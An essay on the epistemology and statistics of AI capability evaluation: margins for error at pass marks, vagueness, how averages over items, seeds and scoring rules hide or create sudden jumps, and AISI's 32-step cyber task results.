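The philosopher Timothy Williamson applies the idea of a margin to knowledge. As Berker explains in *Luminosity Regained*, a margin-for-error principle holds that if someone knows p in one case, then p is also true in any sufficiently similar case. When the cases differ in a single quantity, such as a temperature or a success rate, and m is the margin, the principle becomes:

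If someone knows p when the quantity is x, then p is true at every y for which |x − y| ≤ m.

The principle reflects the idea that knowledge has to be safe from error. If someone correctly guesses which number a friend is thinking of, the guess isn't knowledge, because it could easily have been wrong.

In one of Williamson's examples, a person looks at a crowd and estimates its size. If the margin of error is 1,000 people and 20,000 are present, the observer can know that there are at least 19,000, because that is true of every crowd within 1,000 of the real one. But the observer can't know that there are at least 19,500, even though there are, because that would be false of a crowd of 19,200, which is also within the margin.

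The same reasoning applies to a pass mark. Suppose a model passes if its true success rate is at least 50%, and the margin is 10 points:

1. Someone can know that the model passes only if it would also pass with a true rate 10 points lower. The true rate must therefore be at least 60%.
2. Someone can know that they know this only if they would also know it with a true rate 10 points lower. Since knowing requires at least 60%, the true rate must now be at least 70%.

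Each further level of knowing that one knows requires a true rate 10 points higher, so n levels require a true rate of at least 50 + 10n per cent. Even with a model that never fails, only five levels are possible.

| True success rate | Does the model pass? | Can anyone know that it passes? | Can anyone know that they know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | No | No | No |
| 55% | Yes | No | No |
| 65% | Yes | Yes | No |
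| 75% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These are minimum requirements. A tester who has never run the test doesn't know the result, however high the true rate is.

The same argument applies below the pass mark, so someone can know that a model fails only if its true rate is under 40%. If the test covers a dangerous skill, a tester can therefore know that the model lacks it only if the true rate is well below the mark. Between 40% and 60%, nobody can know whether the model passes or fails.

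Margins also add up between people. Suppose a regulator wants to know that a developer knows that a model passes. If each has a margin of 10 points and the regulator relies only on a separate test, the true rate must be at least 70%. If the margins were 10 and 5 points, the minimum would be 65%.

Many philosophers have accepted the KK principle, which says that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Williamson rejects it, and the pass mark example illustrates the problem. If KK were true, anyone who knew that the model passed would also know that they knew it, and so on without end. Each level of knowledge would require a higher true rate, first at least 60%, then at least 70%, and eventually more than 100%, which is impossible. So if the margin applies at every level, either KK is false or nobody can ever know that a model passes.

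### Berker's objection

Williamson's best-known use of the principle concerns feelings. A person feels freezing cold at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon, paying close attention throughout to how cold they feel. Suppose that whenever they feel cold, they know it. By the margin-for-error principle, if they know at one moment that they feel cold, they must still feel cold a millisecond later. They then know that they feel cold at that later moment, so they must also feel cold a millisecond after that. Repeating this step implies that they still feel cold at noon, which contradicts the fact that they feel hot by then. Williamson concludes that people can feel cold without being in a position to know it.

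Berker objects that this looks very much like a sorites argument and that the step from one millisecond to the next needs support. Safety from error rules out false beliefs in similar cases. If the person stops believing that they feel cold at exactly the moment they stop feeling cold, they never have a false belief, so safety alone gives no reason to deny that they knew they felt cold until that moment. Williamson could support this step by assuming that a person who believes they feel cold will still believe it a millisecond later. But that assumption leads by small steps from a true belief at dawn to an absurd one at noon, just like the rule about sweet coffee.

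Williamson answers by appealing to degrees of confidence. The person's confidence that they feel cold falls only slightly in a millisecond. If they no longer feel cold at the next moment, they are still almost as confident that they do, and that confidence is misplaced. Williamson infers that their belief a moment earlier was not reliable enough to be knowledge.

Berker replies by imagining a being whose confidence that it feels cold rises and falls exactly with how cold it feels, so that it stops believing it feels cold just as the feeling stops. Its beliefs seem as reliable as possible, yet Williamson's standard would count the last one before the feeling stops as unreliable. Berker compares the being to a warning light that turns red when a room passes a certain temperature. No real light changes colour instantly, but people can still sensibly rely on one.

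The argument depends on whether feeling cold and believing that one feels cold are connected by their nature. If they are, the belief might stop at exactly the right moment without luck. Berker doesn't settle this, but points out that Williamson's opponents usually accept such a connection, so Williamson can't simply assume there is none.

Berker accepts that a version of the argument works for facts outside the mind, such as whether the temperature outdoors is below a certain level. If someone's belief about the temperature changed at exactly the right millisecond, it would be an accident, because people can't sense temperature that precisely. A model's success rate is also outside the tester's mind, so Berker's objection does little to remove the margin of error from test results.

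### Which margins survive

Other critics accept that observation is inexact but deny that each level of knowledge needs a new margin. Cohen (2023) argues in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle* that a margin describes what a person learns from one inexact observation, not everything the person knows. Dokic and Égré (2009) also think, in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, that Williamson's case against KK treats different things as the same. According to *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008), the key premise of Williamson's case is ambiguous and does not support the conclusion once properly stated.

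If these critics are right, the 60% requirement may hold even if the 70% requirement fails. For example, a regulator who reads the developer's test records can learn what the developer knows without estimating the success rate again, and so doesn't need a second margin.

Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, challenges the principle more directly. Mahtani says Williamson's argument for margins fails when the quantity stays the same in all the similar cases. A finished AI model may be an example, because its true success rate doesn't change under fixed conditions, though the sample of attempts could easily have been different. But a slightly different training run would have produced a slightly different model, so whether the argument fails here depends on which cases count as similar.

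In Williamson's argument about the crowd, Halpern rejects the premise that a person who knows how limited their eyesight is knows that if exactly n people are present, they can't rule out n − 1. The robot can sometimes rule out the number just below the true one. Its sensor may read 2 for a cup with 16 grains, but never for a cup with fewer. If the robot knows how its sensor works, it knows from that reading that the cup doesn't contain 15 grains.

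A defender of Williamson could reply that this was a lucky reading, since the same cup might have given a reading of 1, which is compatible with 15 grains. Halpern's model can express this objection because it separates what someone reports on one occasion from what they would report whatever the reading. Suppose a tester knows that an AI model's score is never more than 5 points from its true rate. The tester can then report that the AI model passes the 50% mark whenever it scores at least 55%. If its true rate is 52%, it might score 57%, and the tester would correctly report a pass. But only a true rate of at least 60% guarantees a score of 55% or more. Halpern proves that, for objective facts like this one, "would report it whatever the reading" matches the notion of clarity in Williamson's theory of vagueness, which includes a margin of error.

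In Halpern's model, testers who report a pass can also report that they are reporting it, without needing a higher score. They do need a higher score to promise that a second tester with an equally accurate test would also report a pass. A score of at least 65% is enough, because the tester can then be sure that the true rate is at least 60%, which guarantees that the second tester would report a pass. The first tester is guaranteed to score at least 65% only if the true rate is at least 70%. So even someone who accepts KK has a practical use for the second margin and its 70% figure.

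Real scores have no hard limit on their error. When the true rate is near 50%, a test needs about 384 independent items to keep chance errors within 5 percentage points 95% of the time, and the errors are larger the other 5% of the time.

### Stipulated and vague cut-offs

A pass mark of 50% is precise because someone chose it. A tester may be unsure whether a model's true success rate is 49% or 51%, but more attempts would reduce the doubt. The phrase "can replace a researcher" is vague, so a tester could know a model's success rate on every research task and still not know whether the phrase applies.

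The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relative borderline cases, which some further method could settle, from absolute ones, which no possible inquiry could settle. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can investigate further by calculating his body mass index, but no amount of investigation will reveal the smallest number of grains that makes a heap. Many AI models near a stipulated threshold are relative borderline cases. A model that does some of a researcher's work well and some badly may be an absolute one.

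A developer who declares that a model "can replace a researcher" if it passes half the tasks in a certain suite gets rid of the phrase's vagueness by replacing its ordinary meaning with a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a speaker can't make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. People can judge the new meaning by how simple and useful it is and how well it fits the clear cases. Nobody can check whether it puts the line in the true place, if there is one, because the answer can't be found in absolute borderline cases.

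According to Watson's *Vagueness* (2026), epistemicists think every statement that applies a vague word is either true or false, even in borderline cases where nobody can know which. The best-known epistemicists, Williamson and Roy Sorensen, accept that vague words therefore have sharp boundaries. On their view, in a long enough series of gradually improving models, one would be the first that could replace a researcher, but nobody could know which.

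Williamson explains this ignorance with margins for error. The exact boundary of a vague word depends on how people use it, and slightly different habits of speech would have put it somewhere else. Someone who correctly says that a model just past the boundary can replace a researcher could easily have been wrong, so they don't know that it can. More testing doesn't help, because the obstacle is the meaning of "can replace a researcher", not the model's success rate. *Knowledge within the margin for error* (Williamson, 2007) defends this explanation against Sorensen, who explains the ignorance differently.

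Other theories attribute the problem to language. Supervaluationists count a vague statement as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making the words precise. They would agree that some model in the series was the first that could replace a researcher, but would say that this is not true of any particular model. According to degree theories, "this model can replace a researcher" becomes a little more true with each release, and the rule that neighbours share a label is almost true at every step. The rule's small errors add up along the series, much as drift does.

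A sharp boundary for a vague label would not imply a jump in the model's capability. Suppose the true success rate rises by half a percentage point with each of a hundred releases. If the epistemicists are right, the label "can replace a researcher" becomes true at one particular release, even though the success rate rises no more there than at any other. Watson defends a version of epistemicism with no sharp boundaries, in which true and false applications of a vague word are scattered irregularly through the borderline region. The label could then become true, false and true again over several releases while the success rate rose steadily.

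## How averaging hides jumps in single skills

An evaluation suite's score is an average over many items, so it can rise by half a point with every release even if the model did not improve gradually on any single item.

Suppose a suite tests 50 skills with ten items each, and a developer runs it on 51 checkpoints from one training run, numbered 0 to 50. At checkpoint 0, the model fails every item. At each later checkpoint, it has gained exactly one more skill, and its success rate on that skill's items has gone from 0 to 100%. The success rate on each skill makes the largest jump possible, yet the total score rises in 50 even steps of 2 percentage points.

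If the developer drew 500 items at random for each checkpoint, the margin of error for the difference between two scores near 50% would be about 6 points, so a 2-point step would not stand out. Only the first and last steps would, because scores near 0% and 100% vary less. The steps would be easier to detect if the developer used the same 500 items for every checkpoint. At each step, ten items would then change from fail to pass and none would change back, which gives a p-value of about 0.002 in McNemar's test.

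The developer would then know that the model had improved, but the total would still not show whether one skill had jumped or all 50 had drifted up by 2 points. The item-by-item record does show this. Between checkpoints 25 and 26, the two cases would look like this:

| | One skill jumps | All skills drift |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50% to 52% | 50% to 52% |
| Items that change from fail to pass | 10 | about 130 |
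| Items that change from pass to fail | 0 | about 120 |
| Largest change in any skill's true success rate | 100 points | 2 points |

In the drift column, the true success rate on every item is assumed to rise from 50% to 52%, so many items change in both directions by chance. In the jump column, all ten changes fall within one skill. If ten of the 250 items the model previously failed had flipped at random, the chance of all ten falling within one skill would be less than one in a quadrillion.

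Broader suites hide jumps better because each skill counts for less of the average. The jumps also have to come at different times to stay hidden. If the model had learned 10 of the 50 skills at the same checkpoint, the average would have risen by an obvious 20 points.

Gains and losses can also cancel in an average. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that a model can suddenly get much better at grammar on some sentences and much worse on others during training, and that the overall score may show neither change.

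Real items rarely flip as cleanly as those in the example. In *STEM*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran eight sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on six benchmarks. They expected that if a model of one size passed an item, every larger one would too. About 66% of the items in GPQA, a set of hard science questions, broke this pattern, as did 38% in MMLU and 13% in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Hu and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had memorised some answers, but guessing could explain much of the result. GPQA offers four answers per question, and eight models that only guessed would break the pattern on about 85% of items. A tester therefore needs several items per skill, or several attempts per item, before treating a flip as good evidence of a change in skill.

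### Splitting up the loss

Developers who monitor a training run usually watch the loss. A language model's loss on each token (a word or part of a word) is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token when predicting what came next. The average over many tokens usually falls smoothly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for sudden changes that this average could hide, without choosing in advance which skills to examine.

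Researchers record the loss on each token separately at every checkpoint, then group tokens whose loss curves have similar shapes. If a few hundred tokens all become easier to predict at the same time, they probably depend on the same skill. The grouping algorithm leaves out tokens that fit no group.

Even the loss on a single token can hide jumps if the token depends on several skills. To get the tens digit of 347 + 285, a model has to add 4 and 8 and carry a 1 from the units. If it learns the two skills at different times, the token's loss combines two drops and may look gradual.

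To separate the drops, Kangaslahti and colleagues developed a method called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). A model with 9 million weights is a point in a space of 9 million dimensions, and training moves the point. POLCA estimates how much of each change in a token's loss came from movement in particular directions. To choose the directions, Kangaslahti and colleagues go through the checkpoints in order. At each one they add the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, at right angles to the directions they already have. (In mathematical terms, it is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, after removing the earlier directions.)

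For one token and one direction, the contribution to the change in loss between two checkpoints is roughly:

slope × movement + ½ × curvature × movement²

"Movement" is how far the weights moved in that direction, and the slope and curvature describe how the token's loss varies along it. Adding up these contributions from the start of training gives each token a separate curve for every direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues then group the tokens again, one direction at a time, so the same token can now belong to a group for carrying in one direction and a group for tens digits in another.

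They date a breakthrough to the training step t at which a curve f bends most sharply, which is where this expression is largest:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Δ is a fixed number of training steps. A group of tokens has a hidden breakthrough if the average of these dates comes after a cut-off, τ, beyond which the ordinary loss curve is flat. For a falling loss, the expression is largest where a drop levels off, so it marks the end of the drop rather than its start. Every curve has a sharpest bend, even if it is a gentle one, so the definition is better at showing when a change happened than how sudden it was.

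### Carrying digits and English grammar

The first experiment tested the method on skills that Kangaslahti and colleagues knew in advance. They trained a model with 9 million weights to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and followed its loss on the 5,000 digits in the answers to 1,250 sums. Grouping the plain loss curves largely separated the digits by position, such as tens and hundreds, but not by whether they involved a carry. Even in the group with the most carries, only 51% of the digits involved one. That is little better than a random mix, since two random digits add up to ten or more 45% of the time.

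Carries made up 97% of the best POLCA group. The ordinary loss curve was flat after step 1,000, but 36% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after that point, compared with none of the plain-loss groups.

The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because POLCA produces new groups for each of up to 50 directions and the 97% comes from the best of all those groups. Random directions did nearly as well on carrying, where their best group reached 90%, but only 3% of their groups had a late breakthrough. Splitting the loss along almost any set of directions may be enough to find carrying, but finding late changes seems to depend on choosing the directions well.

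For the English experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a model with 40 million weights on Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions. They dropped four directions along which the average loss had risen. In 22 of the other 26, at least one group had a simple grammatical label, meaning one that used at most two parts of speech. One such group was the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. When they grouped the plain loss curves instead, they found only one fairly simple skill, finishing nouns that span several tokens, and no breakthroughs except very early in training.

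Nobody has a list of the true skills in English, so this experiment has no equivalent of the 97% figure. The labels also miss any skill that parts of speech can't describe. Both models are tiny. The method needs frequent checkpoints and compute-heavy curvature calculations, although Kangaslahti and colleagues think directions that take less compute to find would work almost as well. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) adds that a sudden change on a task doesn't show whether the model learned one reusable computation or several partial ones.

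Many of the breakthroughs that POLCA finds are sudden only along one direction in the space of weights. The actual loss on the same tokens often fell smoothly, so the model's success rate on them may never have jumped. POLCA can show that the model learned parts of a skill at different times, but to find out whether a model has suddenly gained a dangerous skill, a safety tester still needs success rates on items that test it.

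### Averaging over random seeds

Averages over models can mislead in a similar way. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small models of each size to add long numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers.

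At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that mostly solved the longer sums and one that mostly failed them. If q is the share of models in the high group, the average score is:

q × (average of the high group) + (1 − q) × (average of the low group)

Suppose that on one skill, some models score 90% and the rest score 0%. If 30% of small models, 50% of medium models and 70% of large models are in the high-scoring group, the average scores are 27%, 45% and 63%. These averages look like steady progress, even though every model scores either 0% or 90%.

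Developers usually train only one model of each size, so the scores they see depend on which group each model lands in. If the small model happens to land in the low group and the medium one in the high group, the score jumps from 0 to 90%. If the models of successive sizes all land in the same group, and that group improves a little with size, the score rises smoothly. Zhao and colleagues trained 250 models of each size for a counting task and found both patterns. Seed 93 produced the sharpest jump and seed 205 the straightest line, with the same data and settings.

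Some changes across seeds were sudden. On the addition task, a high-scoring group appeared once the models had three layers. With most seeds, models made the jump only at larger sizes, so a developer who trained one model per size would probably have overestimated the size needed to learn the task.

In a test of English grammar, models had to turn statements into questions. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100% because they had learned the English rule for moving the auxiliary verb. Some, however, had learned a shortcut based on word order and scored 0%. The average therefore describes a typical three-layer model fairly well, but not a typical six-layer one.

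Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it by resetting the final layers of two Qwen2.5 models 80 times each, then training each version further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the versions of the smaller model, which has half a billion weights, split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All versions of the larger model, which has 1.5 billion weights, scored around 25% or better. The split therefore mostly reflected answer format rather than knowledge of the subjects.

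Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups of models when they measured loss on the test questions instead of accuracy. This is evidence against the view that sudden abilities are only a product of pass-or-fail scoring. But the models' losses on the training text formed a single cluster, so a developer tracking only training loss would not have seen the split.

### A small model of Shakespeare

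In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million weights to write like Shakespeare one character at a time, and sampled its text over 600 epochs. In all five seeds, several features of the text shifted at around epochs 230 to 250 while the loss curves stayed smooth. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed, and the model began to use new correct words more quickly.

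Hong and Hong also counted the correct words in each stretch of 21 words and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. For rare events that occur independently, this ratio is about 1. It fell below 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect ones, which Hong and Hong interpret as a sign that the model had started to use words in a more regular way. But a stretch of 21 words can't contain more than 21 correct ones. If 90% of words are correct and the errors fall at random, the ratio is 0.1 for correct words and 0.9 for incorrect ones. A rising share of correct words could therefore produce the whole pattern without any new regularity.

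All the measures come from the same generated text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than Hong and Hong suggest. The increase in word length is more convincing, but they observed it in only one model design trained on one small text dataset.

### Do the results carry over to frontier systems?

The most advanced models are many thousands of times larger than most of the models in these experiments. Evidence from somewhat larger models suggests that the smooth loss curve still hides sudden changes, but it is less clear how much the random seed matters.

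In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights. They fitted a falling logistic curve to the loss on each token and took its midpoint as the time the model learned that token.

In a run with 300 billion tokens of training text, the average of these fitted curves closely matched the smooth overall loss. As in the 50-skill example, but on a much larger scale, the drops had much the same shape for every kind of text and differed mainly in timing. Loss dropped early for general prose and late for code.

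Wang and colleagues also trained a model on artificial arithmetic problems, with equal numbers at each of ten levels of difficulty. The overall loss fell in almost a straight line instead of its usual curve, which supports the idea that the spread of learning times determines the shape of the loss curve. But predicting one token in one sentence is a much narrower ability than the ones safety testers care about, and an S-shaped curve can fit a fairly gradual decline as well as a sudden one.

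In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied abilities that are easier to recognise. They used Pythia models, which have published checkpoints, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. In one task, the model saw the digits 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8 and had to continue with 9. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The jump came at different times for different seeds, and never came for some of the smaller models. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

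Baherwani and colleagues also traced the jump to a few attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When they copied these heads' patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the ability. They leave open whether the same holds for more sophisticated abilities or for models with more than a billion weights.

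Wang and colleagues found that the same token became easier to predict at about the same time in three runs with different seeds, while Baherwani and colleagues found large differences in timing. The kind of test probably explains much of this disagreement. Wang and colleagues measured predictions on text like the training data, whereas continuing a repeated list is a more unusual task, and Zhao and colleagues' longest sums went beyond anything in training.

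Seeds may matter less in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models with different seeds disagree about the next token. Larger models came back into closer agreement late in training, while smaller ones never did. But agreement was less reliable for rare words than for common ones, and the same could be true of rare skills. The two groups in Zhao and colleagues' experiments also appeared at sizes where models were barely able to learn the task. Even the largest model will have some skills it can barely learn, and developers rarely train such a model twice to check whether the result would differ.

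All this evidence comes from models learning to predict text. Developers now also train their best models extensively with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks, and abilities could develop in a different pattern during that stage.

### Publishing results for every item

Every benchmark run produces a result for each item, which gives testers much of the information they need to see what an average hides. But testers routinely discard these results once they have the total, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). The paper calls on testers to publish each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score whenever law and ethics allow. Its OpenEval archive contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

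With such records, outsiders could look for groups of items whose results flip together between releases, and for losses cancelled out by gains elsewhere. They could also find faulty questions and investigate whether a model had memorised the answers. A higher total can't show whether a model has become more capable or has seen the questions before.

Item-level results don't remove sampling noise. In the 50-skill example, a change from 0 to 10 correct answers out of 10 is clear even after correcting for 50 comparisons. A jump from 50% to 90% in a single skill is much harder to detect. With separate items at each checkpoint, a tester would need 40 to 50 items per skill, or 2,000 to 2,500 in total, to detect it 80% of the time after the same correction. The tester also has to decide which items belong to which skill, or group them by when their results change, as Kangaslahti and colleagues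 did with losses.

Pass-or-fail results for 500 items at 51 checkpoints would fit in about 3 kilobytes, although full records of agents working for hours take up far more space. A greater problem is that developers may train on published items, deliberately or by accident, which makes later scores less informative. Testers also have to convert their results to a common format, and someone has to maintain the archive. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* considers these problems manageable compared with the harm of relying on poorly checked scores.

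Publishing the questions and answers from tests of dangerous skills could help an attacker. A tester could instead publish an anonymous number for each item, the skill it tests, and whether each model passed. Outsiders could then find every jump in the 50-skill example, but they could not check whether each item tests its labeled skill.

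## How the choice of score creates or removes jumps

Even a full record of item-by-item results depends on what the grader counts as a success. A grader can pass a model only if it finishes the whole task, give marks for each part, or record how much probability the model gave to the right answer. Each rule defines a different success rate, so changing the rule can create a jump or replace one with a gradual improvement, even if the model is the same and there is no sampling noise.

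### A task with 32 steps

Suppose a task has 32 steps and a model completes each one independently with probability p. The chance of completing the whole task is p³². A more lenient grader could mark each step separately, or count how many steps the model completes before its first failure. That count averages p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p).

| Reliability per step | Steps passed, marking each separately | Average steps before first failure | Attempts that complete the task |
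|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

As reliability goes from 90% to 99%, the score for separately marked steps rises by 9 points and the completion rate rises by 69. One more point of reliability adds about 1 point to the completion rate when reliability is near 90%, and about 23 points when it is near 99%. Partial credit can also rise steeply. If the attempt ends at the first failure, the average number of steps completed triples over the same range.

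The cliff also depends on how the tester measures progress on the horizontal axis. If each new model halves the per-step failure rate, from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, the completion rate rises from 0.1% to 3%, 19%, 44% and 67%. Plotted model by model, that looks like fairly steady progress. Capability has no natural units that would make one axis correct.

Partial credit can also hide a real jump. Suppose a model always completes the first 31 steps of a 32-step task and always fails the last, then learns the last step between two checkpoints. Its score rises from 97% to 100% if each step is marked separately, while its completion rate rises from zero to 100%. If the missing step had been the twelfth, a grader who stopped at the first failure would have counted 11 successful steps at the first checkpoint and 32 at the second.

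### Pass marks

A task's score can jump suddenly even if the task has few steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes a grader that converts a continuous score Z into a pass or a fail. The benchmark then reports only the probability that Z is greater than the pass mark τ.

How steeply the pass rate rises depends on how much the items vary, as with the slopes of whole benchmarks. Suppose the average score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in model size, and individual scores follow a bell curve around that average. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the pass rate climbs from about 2% to 98% as the average rises by 8 points, which takes a roughly sixfold increase in size. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the same climb takes a 10,000-fold increase, even though the average improves at the same rate.

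### "The Last Ones"

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a 32-step task called "The Last Ones" that simulates an attack on a company's computer network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the task, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished it.

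UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, later tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on the same task. The last column below shows how many completions the 32-step calculation predicts from each model's average, assuming that all steps are equally hard and each attempt ends at the first failure.

| Model | Average steps completed | Completions in 10 attempts | Predicted completions |
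|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 | 4.6 |

All three models completed the task less often than predicted. Ten attempts are too few to conclude much from this, but the later steps may be harder than the earlier ones. A model may also be able to retry a failed step until it reaches its limit of 100 million tokens. The calculation explains why completions can rise much faster than steps, but it describes this task only roughly.

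The two scores give different impressions of how much Mythos Preview had improved. Completions went from none to 3 in 10, while the average number of steps rose from 16 to 22. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog analysis from May 2026, argues that the first completion did not imply a large jump, because Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt. Older models had all scored zero completions, so completions offered no trend for comparison. On average steps, the analysis puts Mythos Preview slightly ahead of the trend. Across several cybersecurity tests, it gives a rough median estimate of less than a month ahead.

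AISI takes the change more seriously, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* places Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has observed. Part of the disagreement comes from the use of yet another score. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Both models were well above the earlier trend on that measure, although AISI did not know whether a new trend had begun.

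AISI also tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6 had finished it 0 times and the earlier checkpoint 3 times. By Fisher's exact test, neither the step from 0 to 3 (p = 0.21) nor the step from 3 to 6 (p = 0.37) is significant, but the difference between 0 and 6 is (p = 0.01). The five imaginary models showed the same pattern.

Step counts have limits too. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that you can't tell from the record of its progress whether it lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep planning over a long task. This affects what a tester should expect next, because if a single step is blocking the model, learning that step could make many later ones possible at once.

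### The dispute over emergent abilities

The wider argument about sudden abilities began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. They plotted accuracy against scale on a range of benchmarks and found many sharp rises. In a later discussion, quoted in Havlík's *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they pointed out that many abilities instead improve smoothly with scale and that some get worse.

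Three-digit addition is a well-known case. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) recounts that a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. They argued that all-or-nothing scores produce sharp and seemingly unpredictable rises, while continuous scores for the same models show smooth and predictable improvement. They objected to treating the resulting jumps as unpredictable but, as Havlík notes, didn't want researchers to stop using all-or-nothing scores.

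A rough calculation shows how this could work for addition. Suppose every answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently. The success rate per digit is then the cube root of the success rate per sum:

| Model size (weights) | Sums right | Implied digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The model sizes are unevenly spaced, since 6 to 13 billion parameters is about one doubling and 13 to 175 billion is nearly four. Accuracy on whole sums rises by about 6 points per doubling at first and 19 later, so progress seems to speed up. Accuracy on individual digits rises by about 19 points per doubling at first and 13 later. These figures are only illustrative, because many of the real answers have four digits and mistakes in neighbouring digits are probably related. But the apparent acceleration disappears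 once the calculation accounts for the scoring rule and the spacing.

One reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that their explanation doesn't cover every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by training loss instead of size. On some tasks, performance was no better than guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, and then it improved. The threshold remained when they used continuous scores.

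Some of the small-model experiments on averaging support this reply. Baherwani and colleagues found sharp rises, and Zhao and colleagues found two groups of models. Both results appeared on continuous measures, so scoring that gives credit only for perfect answers can't explain them.

Havlík objects instead that changing the score doesn't change whether the model has acquired the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues could accept this, since their claim was about how suddenly and unpredictably abilities arrive. Havlík also criticises Wei and colleagues' definition for relying on a comparison with smaller models. If developers had only built large models, those models would have the same abilities, but under that definition nobody could call the abilities emergent.

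Krakauer and colleagues think both sides use the word "emergence" too loosely. They argue that in the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when it becomes possible to describe the whole more simply and still predict its behaviour. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes flowing water without tracking every molecule. This definition doesn't require a sudden change, so an ability that develops gradually could be emergent and one that appears suddenly might not be. Evidence of emergence in this sense would have to come from inside the model. For a safety tester who wants to know whether the next model will suddenly be able to do something dangerous, the shape of the curve matters more than whether the ability is called emergent.

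The test conditions can also cause a jump. Krakauer and colleagues cite an argument that larger models gain many of these abilities because they make better use of examples in the prompt. Zhao therefore recommends repeating the test without examples and with different prompts, as well as trying a continuous score and separating easy items from hard ones. A claim of a sudden new ability is stronger if the jump still appears under all of these changes.

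### Log-probability against accuracy

The most common continuous score is the log-probability of the right answer, which is the loss with its sign reversed. It improves long before a model starts answering correctly, because a rise in probability from 0.01% to 0.1% raises the score as much as a rise from 10% to 100%.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small language models of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million weights, on eight tasks such as sorting, addition and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of task, level and model size. At every checkpoint, Billa recorded accuracy and log-probability on 1,000 examples per task and level.

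Billa counted a task as learned once accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three consecutive checkpoints, which happened in 142 of the 144 combinations. Log-probability passed the midpoint between its initial and final values 3 to 15 times earlier in training, when the models typically still got only 0 to 15% of answers right.

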